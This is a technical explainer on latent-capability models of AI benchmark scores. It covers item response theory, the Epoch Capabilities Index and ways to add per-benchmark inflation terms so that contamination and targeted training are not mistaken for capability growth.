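# Latent-capability models with benchmark-specific inflation terms

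## Benchmark scores, capability and inflation

A latent-capability model is a statistical model that estimates an AI system's ability from its scores on many tests. The ability is called "latent" because nobody can observe it directly. The estimates put AI systems from different years on one scale, and the slope of the line through them is used to measure how fast AI is improving. But scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability, for instance because the test questions were in a system's training data. An inflation term represents this part of a score in the model, separately for each test, so that analysts do not mistake it for capability.

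### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In one of its examples, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match with the reference answer.

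A benchmark score can be observed, but the capability it is meant to measure has to be inferred. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what being capable at the task means. The inference can go wrong for mundane reasons. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and an AI model solves one if its code change passes a set of automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether a score of 60% means that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) One reason for doubt is that maintainers of real projects review changes and may reject them, while the benchmark relies only on automated tests.

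Sometimes the test itself is faulty. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's tasks and estimates that about 30% are broken, because some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the tasks are both broken and passed, and it is hard to say what a pass on those tasks measures.

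*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Capability is closer to generalized accuracy. Even on a sound test, an AI model that has memorized the questions can have very high benchmark accuracy and much lower generalized accuracy, and readers cannot detect the gap from the score alone.

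### Why analysts use logits

Percentages are an awkward scale for measuring growth because they run out at 100. An AI model at 95% can gain at most five more points however much it improves. The usual remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score written as a fraction. It stretches the ends of the scale:

| Score | Logit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
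| 95% | 2.94 |

Raising a benchmark score from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41 logits. Raising it from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75 logits, nearly twice as much for half the percentage points. This matches a reasonable intuition about errors, since the first step removes a fifth of an AI model's mistakes and the second removes half.

A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, avoids this by modeling each answer as right or wrong and applying the logit to the probability of a right answer, which never quite reaches 0 or 1. Guessing also complicates the logit scale, since an AI model that answers at random will still get about 25% on four-option multiple choice.

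### The measurement equation

In words: an AI model's score on a benchmark, in logits, is the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope, plus inflation, plus noise. In symbols, for AI model m and benchmark b:

logit(score_mb) = a_b(θ_m − D_b) + δ_mb + noise

Here θ_m is latent capability. The difficulty D_b is the capability at which an uninflated model scores 50%, and the slope a_b sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The inflation δ_mb is the part of the result that exceeds what the model's capability predicts and would not carry over to an equivalent new test, whatever the cause. For example, if the slope is 1, the difficulty is 1 and the capability is 2, then without inflation the logit is 1 and the score is 73%. Inflation of 0.5 raises the logit to 1.5 and the score to 82%.

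Most of this equation is already in use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit the capability, difficulty and slope terms to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, with no term for inflation. Other work already includes systematic error. Jo and Wilson start from the oldest model in educational testing, in which a score is a true score plus random error, and add terms for factors such as question phrasing that shift an AI model's results in a consistent direction. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a score as latent quality plus systematic bias plus noise, and list contamination and strategic optimization among the sources of the bias. No published capability index seems to combine these terms and estimate δ_mb alongside θ_m, so the full equation is still a proposal for how to build one.

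Noise averages out as the number of questions grows, but the inflation term δ_mb does not. Suppose an AI model gets 60 of 100 questions right. The random selection of questions alone gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. With 10,000 questions the margin falls to about one point, but if all the questions were in the training data, the inflation stays the same.

### Contamination and targeted training

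Contamination, also called leakage, means that test items or close copies of them are in an AI model's training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. The model then produced other questions from the same test set, with their reference answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test set this way, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

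That 80% is evidence of a leak, but it does not give the size of the inflation, δ_mb. ERNIE ordinarily scores 91.2% on GSM8K, and 17.2% when the researchers mark every leaked question wrong. Only about 20% of the questions can then earn credit, so the model must have answered about 86% of them correctly. Comparing 86% with 91.2% gives a rough estimate that the leak raised the score by perhaps half a logit. The true effect could be larger, because the model may have memorized questions that it did not happen to recite, or smaller, if the remaining questions are harder than the rest.

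Targeted training means training on tasks or formats like a benchmark's without using its test items. The same work contains a likely example. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model that writes and edits code, succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at 89 tasks from a coding benchmark, but in 68.0% on versions of them with slightly changed requirements or starting code. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. A model with the general skill should be able to handle small changes, so the drops suggest that some of their skill was specific to the familiar tasks, although the changed tasks may simply be harder.

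*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) makes the same distinction, between contamination by single test samples and "biased overtraining" on a whole task. Overtraining is harder to call inflation outright, because practice at multiple-choice questions will help on any new multiple-choice test but may do nothing for the same questions in another form. How much of the gain counts as inflation therefore depends on what one accepts as an equivalent new test.

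### Inflated levels and inflated growth

When measuring the speed of progress, the timing of inflation matters more than its size. In an example with invented numbers, three AI models are released a year apart with true capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, so the true growth rate is 1 unit a year. Benchmarks A and B both have slope 1 and difficulty 1. Only B has inflation, and the table gives three possible histories of that inflation.

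| | A: no inflation | B: same inflation for all | B: inflation grows | B: inflation shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 27% | 38% (δ = 0.5) | 27% (δ = 0) | 50% (δ = 1) |
| Model 2 | 50% | 62% (δ = 0.5) | 62% (δ = 0.5) | 62% (δ = 0.5) |
| Model 3 | 73% | 82% (δ = 0.5) | 88% (δ = 1) | 73% (δ = 0) |
| Yearly growth implied by this column | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Yearly growth, averaging A and B | – | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

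If every model gains the same half logit on B, all three look more capable than they are, but the gaps between them and the growth rate are still correct. In practice even the levels may be correct, because an analyst who estimates B's difficulty from the scores will conclude that B is easier than it really is. If later models gain more, B overstates growth by half. If inflation shrinks, B shows only half the real growth. Model 2 scores 62% in all three histories, so the analyst can't tell from its score alone which one happened.

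The algebra is short. Solve the measurement equation for capability, leaving out noise, and the capability that benchmark b implies is θ_m + δ_mb/a_b. Subtract an earlier model from a later one and divide by the years between them:

implied growth = g + (δ_later − δ_earlier) / (a_b × years)

where g is the true growth rate. Any inflation that the two models share cancels, and what is left is the change in inflation. The slope matters as well, because on a benchmark with a flat slope the same inflation in logits passes for a larger gain in capability.

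There is good evidence that benchmark inflation has grown. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices that amount to targeted training. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of world knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. The newer models' advantage therefore came mostly from better preparation for the tests. Because the comparison holds computing power fixed, it doesn't measure any progress that came from using more of it.

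SWE-bench Verified may be a more recent example. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concludes that gains on it increasingly reflect how much a model was exposed to the benchmark in training. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that the models had been exposed to the benchmark, but not how much of the six-point rise was due to that exposure.

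Inflation can also shrink over time, though this case is less familiar. Developers might get better at filtering test items out of their data, or a heavily contaminated model might hold the top score one year and lose it to a clean one the next. Correcting for inflation therefore does not always lower the estimated growth rate. A confounded gain may also reflect some real improvement. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes benchmark gains as partly shallow and explicitly stops short of calling them illusory.

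### Priors, posteriors and intervals

Inflation can't be observed directly, so any estimate of it needs assumptions. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst can state these as a prior, which is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The analyst might put most of the probability for δ_mb between 0 and 1 logit, and others can then dispute that choice.

A posterior is the distribution that results from combining the prior with the data. Analysts with different priors end up with similar posteriors if the data are informative; otherwise, each posterior stays close to its prior. Someone who had only benchmark B's scores of 27%, 62% and 88% could explain them by growth of 1.5 a year with constant inflation, or by growth of 1 a year with rising inflation, and would have to rely on the prior to choose between them.

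A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular range contains the true value.

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. A reader can conclude that the quantity lies in that range with 95% probability only if they accept the prior and the statistical model.

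Neither kind of interval covers error from a term that the statistical model leaves out. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability at the frontier, meaning among models that were the most capable at their release, grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Their equation has no inflation term, so the interval does not account for inflation that changes over time. If every benchmark had a slope of 1, inflation that rose by only 0.11 logits a year on all of them would account for a fifth of the measured growth. For a model scoring 50%, that rise is less than three percentage points a year.

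## How capability indices estimate one number from many benchmarks

Capability indices use mathematics from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. AI models are hard to compare for the same reason. Most benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, once new models score close to 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share hardly any tests. An index has to link them through other models that took some of the same tests as each.

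### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of who answered which questions correctly. Its basic idea is that some questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong test-takers from weak ones. *BenchMIRT*, a method for examining benchmarks question by question that the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, builds on this idea.

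The two-parameter logistic model gives each question one number for each of these properties. The probability that AI model m answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a_i(θ_m − d_i))

where d_i is the question's difficulty, a_i is its slope, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a logit back into a probability. Suppose a question has difficulty 1. With a slope of 1, an AI model with capability 2 has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model with capability 0 has a 27% chance. With a slope of 3, the chances are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much better evidence of which kind of model gave it.

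A fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded answers. If only AI models that do well elsewhere get a question right, its estimated difficulty will be high. The analyst can then compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both tests.

### From single questions to whole benchmarks

Results for single questions are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues work with each AI model's average score on a benchmark. They keep the same curve and treat the benchmark as if it were one large question:

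score_mb = σ(a_b(θ_m − D_b))

This is the measurement equation with the inflation and noise left out, written for the score instead of its logit.

The slope means something slightly different for a whole benchmark than for a single question, because it depends heavily on how widely the difficulties of the questions are spread. If every question on an invented benchmark has slope 2 and difficulty 2, an AI model with capability 2 scores 50%, and one with capability 3 scores 88%. If the slopes stay the same but half the questions have difficulty 0 and the other half have difficulty 4, the first model still scores 50%, but the second scores only 56%, because both models get nearly all the easy questions right and miss most of the hard ones.

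A model's predicted score on a benchmark depends only on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4, as released in March 2023, at 1.60. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has difficulty 0 and slope 1 on their scale. The predicted logit is 1 × (1.60 − 0) = 1.60, which corresponds to a score of 83%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an estimated capability of 2.65, so its predicted score is 93%. The predictions differ by only ten percentage points, despite a capability gap of more than one unit, because WinoGrande is easy for both models. On a hypothetical benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, the predicted scores would be 26% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-5.

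### Fitting 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks

The data for the Rosetta Stone fit come from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results. Epoch ran some of the evaluations itself with a consistent setup and took the rest from outside sources, whose setups vary. Ho and colleagues dropped AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, an average of about 7.4 per model. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing.

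They estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from these scores. Every capability and difficulty starts at 0 and every slope at 1. A least-squares procedure then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. Without the penalty, an AI model with only perfect scores would have no finite capability estimate, since a higher value would always fit slightly better.

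The procedure measures the gaps in scores rather than logits, so an error of two percentage points counts the same anywhere on the scale. In logits, a step from 50% to 52% is 0.08, while one from 95% to 97% is 0.53. Scores near the ceiling therefore have little influence on the estimates, whether or not they contain inflation.

Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because only the differences matter. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Ho and colleagues remove both ambiguities by using WinoGrande as an anchor, with its slope fixed at 1 and its difficulty at 0. One unit of capability then equals one logit on WinoGrande.

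WinoGrande is an anchor by convention, and nothing in the procedure checks that its scores are free of inflation. The choice of anchor can change the estimated growth rate. In the earlier example of invented benchmarks A and B, three AI models released a year apart have logits of −1, 0 and 1 on A, which has no inflation, and −1, 0.5 and 2 on B, where inflation grows. With free slopes, a single set of capabilities reproduces both sets of logits exactly, with B's slope one and a half times A's. Estimated growth is the true 1 unit a year if the analyst fixes A's slope at 1, but 1.5 units if the analyst fixes B's slope at 1 instead. The fit is perfect either way, so it can't show which benchmark is the better anchor.

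Ho and colleagues measure growth by fitting a straight line to the estimated capabilities of the frontier models. The line rises 0.55 units a year, which is about the distance from GPT-4.5, at 2.09, to GPT-5. On WinoGrande, a year of growth at that rate would raise GPT-4's predicted score from 83% to 90%. The rate is an average over the whole period, and growth appears to have sped up in 2024.

The predictions are good for benchmarks with plenty of data, accounting on average for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. On the newest benchmarks, most AI models score close to zero, where the curve is flat, and the researchers think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are somewhat too high.

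### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch used this approach to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it keeps up to date. The index uses the same curve with the same three kinds of parameter, but Epoch has changed how it estimates them. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

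A Bayesian fit needs a likelihood, which is a formula for how probable each observed score would be if the parameters had particular values. According to the methodology page of Epoch AI, scores scatter around the curve according to a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. The standard deviation is

2s_b√(p(1 − p))

where p is the expected score and s_b is a noise level that the fit estimates for each benchmark. If s_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is ten percentage points around an expected score of 50%, six points around 90% and two points around 99%. Because a beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, Epoch first moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999.

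The priors on capability and difficulty give equal weight to every value from −50 to 50 on the statistical model's raw scale. The slopes share a prior whose width is estimated from all the benchmarks, which keeps a slope with little data from taking an extreme value. The priors do not depend on release dates or computing power, so the method does not assume growth in capability. It also has no parameter for inflation.

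Epoch sets its published scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. An AI model appears in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after an adjustment that makes benchmarks comparable. Epoch reports each AI model's posterior mean with a 90% credible interval.

Epoch AI illustrates the role of the slope with WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills on unusual tasks, and ARC-AGI, which consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 points. The last row of the table adds an illustrative calculation of how many points half a logit of inflation would appear to add to a model's capability if that benchmark were the only evidence.

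| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points mistaken for capability (δ = 0.5) | 6.3 | 2.4 |

The frontier has recently been rising by 14 points a year, so the same half logit on WeirdML would look like more than five months of progress, and on ARC-AGI it would look like two months. In the full index, an AI model's scores on other benchmarks would shrink both effects.

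That figure of 14 points comes from a trend analysis by Epoch AI, which used index data from September 1, 2026. The analysis fits one line to ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, whose scores rose by 6 points a year. It fits a second line to thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Their scores rose by 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

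The two growth estimates are roughly compatible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year. Both estimates use Epoch's benchmark data and the same curve, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The choice of anchors also limits what readers can learn from the number of points. The index defines the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released less than 14 months later, as 20 points. If a quarter of the measured gap were inflation, the index would still show 20 points, but each point would represent less capability. For this reason, Epoch AI's FAQ calls absolute slope values meaningless and treats only changes in slope as evidence of faster or slower progress. Steady inflation could therefore leave a comparison such as 14 points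 against 6 intact, but inflation that sped up after 2024 would distort it.

### Where inflation goes when the equation has no term for it

When a latent-capability model has no inflation term, score inflation shifts its other parameter estimates or stays in the residuals, which are the gaps between actual and predicted scores. The outcome depends on which AI models have inflated scores and on which benchmarks.

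In an invented example, four AI models each take the same four benchmarks, all with a slope of 1. The scores have no noise, and the analyst fits the logits by ordinary least squares with the slopes held fixed. The table shows how 0.8 logits of inflation changes the estimates. Changes in capability are relative to the other models, and changes in difficulty are relative to the other benchmarks.

| Inflation of 0.8 logits | Capability | Difficulty | Residuals |
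|---|---|---|---|
| All four models, on benchmark B only | No change | B looks 0.8 easier | None |
| One model, on all four benchmarks | That model looks 0.8 better | No change | None |
| One model, on benchmark B only | That model looks 0.2 better | B looks 0.2 easier | +0.45 on B, −0.15 on the model's other tests |

The first row is the harmless case of inflation that all the models share, which leaves the growth rate correct.

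The second row is much worse, because all the inflation goes into the capability estimates and the fit is still perfect. Inflation can distort estimated growth in the same way. If the four AI models came out a year apart and had 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 logits of inflation on every benchmark, the estimated growth rate would be too high by 0.2 logits a year, and the residuals would still be zero, so the analyst couldn't use them to detect the error. Epoch AI acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that the index overestimates some AI models because developers can optimize for certain benchmarks. It sees some evidence that this is more common for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the proprietary ones than they are.

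In the third row, slightly more than half of the inflation appears as a residual on B. A quarter of it raises the AI model's estimated capability. Because that estimate is now too high, the model seems to do worse than expected on its three other tests. The fit also lowers its predictions for the remaining scores by 0.05, so the parts do not add up to exactly 0.8. The capability estimate moves less when each model has more benchmarks. If the slopes are equal, the estimate for a model with seven scores would rise by about a seventh of the inflation on any one of them.

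Even a visible residual is hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in Python projects, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers read this as weak evidence that the companies specialize, Anthropic in code and Google DeepMind in images. That is plausible, and a coding advantage that carries over to new coding tests is not inflation. But OpenAI found that frontier models had been exposed to SWE-bench Verified in training, and memorized bug fixes would produce the same kind of residual.

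Small residuals are also hard to distinguish from noise. Half a logit of inflation raises an expected score from 50% to 62%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that increase is only 1.2 standard deviations, and scores without inflation would often land as far above the curve.

### What the error bars include

The published error bars mostly show how tightly the available scores constrain the estimates, assuming the equation is right. For individual AI models, Ho and colleagues use a sensitivity check in which they shift a model's estimated capability until the total error of the fit rises by 5%, then take the size of that shift as the error bar. These bars show which estimates are poorly constrained, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

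The ECI's credible intervals cover the scatter of scores around the curve and the uncertainty about benchmark difficulties and slopes. They describe each AI model's position relative to two anchors whose scores are fixed, so they tend to widen with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's trend data, the interval for GPT-5.1, which is almost level with the anchor GPT-5, runs from 148.6 to 150.8. The interval for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, runs from 85.6 to 103.4.

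The trend analysis uses the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in the growth rate. The bootstrap repeats an estimate on many randomly redrawn versions of the data. Epoch AI computes the frontier line in each of 500 such versions, and the middle 90% of the slopes form the interval. This interval captures the uncertainty from limited and noisy scores. But if newer AI models have more inflation on all benchmarks, the redrawn data contain it too, and all 500 slopes will be too steep.

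The intervals also assume that the scale's spacing is meaningful. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark data may be only ordinal, meaning they can show that one AI model is better than another, but not by how much. A small step in score can mean a large step in capability, or the reverse. If that is right, the data alone cannot show whether progress is speeding up. On this view, equal distances on the ECI are equal because the analyst chose a logistic curve, and a different curve on a stretched scale could fit the same scores.

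The capability scale can be tied to a measure outside the benchmarks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, which accounts for 85% of the variation. By this relationship, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons doubling about every four months. *BRIDGE* (2026) applies the two-parameter logistic model to tasks from several benchmarks and also finds a linear relationship, between a task's estimated difficulty for AI and the logarithm of human completion time. It estimates that time horizons double about every six months.

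The line may not be straight everywhere, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. This supports part of the essay's complaint. Human time makes the scale easier to understand, but equal steps in the logarithm of time are not always equal steps in difficulty for AI.

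Forecast intervals also depend on the assumed shape of the growth curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis with an IRT model, fitted four shapes to METR's task data and found that they matched the existing results equally well. With a straight line, the 95% credible interval for when time horizons reach 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033. With a quadratic curve, it runs from July 2028 to March 2032. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which curve is right, so a reader who sees only one will underestimate the total uncertainty.

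### Question-level and benchmark-level data

Ho and colleagues use whole-benchmark scores because they are easier to find than question-level results, which lets an index cover more kinds of task. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles the weight of its questions, because the fit treats the halves as two benchmarks. In a question-level fit, each question counts once however the analyst groups them.

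Question-level data are also far richer. Ai2 fitted its statistical model to the results of 100 AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, potentially up to 3.4 million answers, compared with the 1,324 scores behind the Rosetta Stone fit. Its method allows for several abilities, and Ai2 found two main ones, general reasoning and safety, without specifying which ability each benchmark was meant to measure. Some benchmarks mixed the two. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, was much more closely related to reasoning. In an index with a single capability number, a mixture like this would produce residuals unrelated to inflation.

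Variation within a benchmark can also affect headline figures. METR's published horizons assume that a task is about as hard as most others of its length, but two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* accounts for this variation and finds horizons for 80% success that are roughly a tenth as long. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has appendices on estimating task difficulty, time-horizon diagnostics and a modelling method called MCI.

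Answers to individual questions can also show signs of a leak that are lost in an average score. Two AI models might each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first gets the 60 easiest right, while the second misses 20 of those but gets 20 of the hardest right. A benchmark-level fit treats the two models as identical, but a question-level fit shows that the second pattern is very unlikely for a model of that capability. The hard questions may have been in the second model's training data, or it may have an unusual mix of skills, and the analyst would have to look at the questions to tell which. A leak of the whole test is harder to detect because the model improves on both easy and hard questions, so its answers can look like those of a more capable model.

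## Ways to write an inflation term into the model

An inflation term has to specify which AI models gain, on which tests and by how much. The forms below are still proposals for AI, but most have precedents in opinion polling and educational testing, where statisticians have long had to separate what they want to measure from the effects of the particular poll or test.

The simplest inflation term is one constant for each benchmark, and the most detailed treats every question separately. The table shows how fast the number of unknowns grows. It uses the 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks from the Rosetta Stone fit and assumes, for illustration, that the models come from 20 developers.

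| Form | δ_mb | Extra unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One constant per benchmark | β_b | 38 |
| One term per developer and benchmark | β_fb, where f is the developer of model m | up to 760 |
| One term per model and benchmark | a separate value for each pair, held near zero by a prior | 1,324 |
| Mixture over questions | depends on which questions model m has seen | one per model and question |

### Why measurement error is not enough

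Classical measurement theory assumes that errors have a mean of zero. Inflation does not average out, even over many benchmarks, because leaked questions raise scores and almost never lower them.

The structured capabilities model shows how far mean-zero error can go. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, starts from two existing methods. Latent factor models, which come from psychology, explain scores by a few hidden abilities plus error, but ignore how large an AI model is. Observational scaling laws take size into account, but extract capabilities from benchmark scores in a way that leaves no room for measurement error. Kearns joins the two:

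capabilities_m = w log(size_m) + ε_m

transformed score_mb = L_b · capabilities_m + e_mb

Size is the number of trained parameters, w sets how fast each capability rises with size, and L_b describes how much performance on test b depends on each capability. The errors ε and e have mean zero.

Kearns fitted this to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using 19 subtasks of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Adding model size improved AIC and BIC, which measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters, but made two other standard measures of fit slightly worse. The usual linear factor model had produced one dominant factor with 72% of the explained variance, and Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In the structured model, the three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. But a factor model without size, fitted to the same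 transformed scores, gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so transforming the scores probably broke up the dominant factor.

In the thesis, Kearns also tested prediction by holding out each subtask in turn, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the lower 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to predict the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the method without measurement error, and did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one subtask, Temporal sequences, accounted for about 70% of it.

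Kearns mentions contamination as a reason to distrust raw scores, but the statistical model has no term for it. A leak on one subtask would end up partly in e, and a leak on all of them would be counted as capability. Model size can help, since a small model with very high scores is worth checking for contamination. But it may have been trained better, which is part of the progress a capability index should measure.

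### One constant per benchmark

The simplest inflation term is δ_mb = β_b, which assumes that every AI model gains the same number of logits on benchmark b. It adds nothing to the fit, because it can always be folded into the difficulty:

a_b(θ_m − D_b) + β_b = a_b(θ_m − (D_b − β_b/a_b))

An analyst can estimate β_b only with outside information about how hard the benchmark is, for example from a fresh test of the same difficulty.

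An inflation term that is the same for all models does not change the estimated growth rate, but this assumption fails when the models tested on a benchmark span several years. Models trained before the benchmark was published cannot have seen it, so the inflation in later models' scores will look like progress. A natural fix is to let the term depend on exposure, the time between a benchmark's publication and the end of a model's training.

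### One term per developer and benchmark

Developers differ in how they filter training data and in which benchmarks they care about. A term β_fb for each developer f and benchmark b assumes that these habits are stable, so that all models from one developer get the same boost on a given benchmark. The term is similar to a house effect in polling, which is a bias that tends to appear in all of a company's polls because of how it finds respondents and words questions.

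Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005) estimates house effects for five polling organizations in the 2004 Australian election. The data are 66 polls with more than 72,000 interviews, spread over 114 days. The model has two parts:

poll result = α_t + δ_j + sampling error

α_t = α_(t−1) + random daily change

Here α_t is the true share of voters who favor the governing Coalition on day t, and δ_j is the house effect of organization j. Under the second equation, support today is probably close to support yesterday, so the model can estimate support on days without polls. In a capability index, θ_m would replace α_t and β_fb would replace δ_j.

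Some house effects were much larger than the Coalition's estimated gain over the whole campaign, which was about 2 percentage points. An online poll underestimated the Coalition by 5.7 points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 7.3), and a mostly face-to-face poll underestimated it by 4.9. The bias of one telephone poll, Galaxy, was 0.1 points and indistinguishable from zero.

Jackman could estimate these numbers only because the election supplied the true value on the last day, 52.74%. Without that value, the data cannot separate voters' support from the pollsters' bias. In a version written before the election, Jackman got around this by assuming that the house effects average to zero. The election result showed that the assumption was wrong, because the five organizations underestimated the Coalition by 2.8 points on average. The same assumption would be even riskier for benchmarks, because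 contamination pushes every developer's scores in the same direction. AI also has no equivalent of an election result, although a new test that no model could have seen comes fairly close.

Pollsters' house effects held steady during a campaign of a few weeks. Over several years, a developer might begin to filter its data more carefully or start training for a particular test, and a fixed term would then misstate growth in capability. If a company's models all came out in the same year, such as 2026, its terms can also absorb real progress made that year.

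A developer term can also remove genuine skill. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Cartography* that a model's contributor explained about 9% of the variance in Open LLM Leaderboard scores, more than its architecture or deployment type. That 9% includes differences in training quality as well as any inflation.

Two other AI papers treat differences between model families in opposite ways. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies MT-Bench, a chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge, and includes a term for the judge's preference for models from its own provider. It estimates this preference at +0.411 and treats it as a bias to remove. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead makes its family terms part of each model's latent skill. A judge's preference is clearly bias, but when a family does unusually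 well on mathematics tests, either treatment could be right, and the scores on those tests alone can't show which.

### One term per model and benchmark

A more flexible option is to give each pair of AI model and benchmark its own δ_mb. With one new unknown for every score, the model could fit the data perfectly and would explain nothing. A hierarchical prior prevents this by assuming that the terms come from a common distribution, such as

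δ_mb ~ Normal(0, τ_b²)

The model estimates the spread τ_b from the data. If capability and difficulty were known, the estimate of δ_mb would be the residual multiplied by τ_b²/(τ_b² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise. For a score 0.6 logits above the curve, with τ_b = 0.3 and s = 0.3, the estimate is 0.3, so half the residual counts as inflation. With s = 0.1, the estimate is 0.54.

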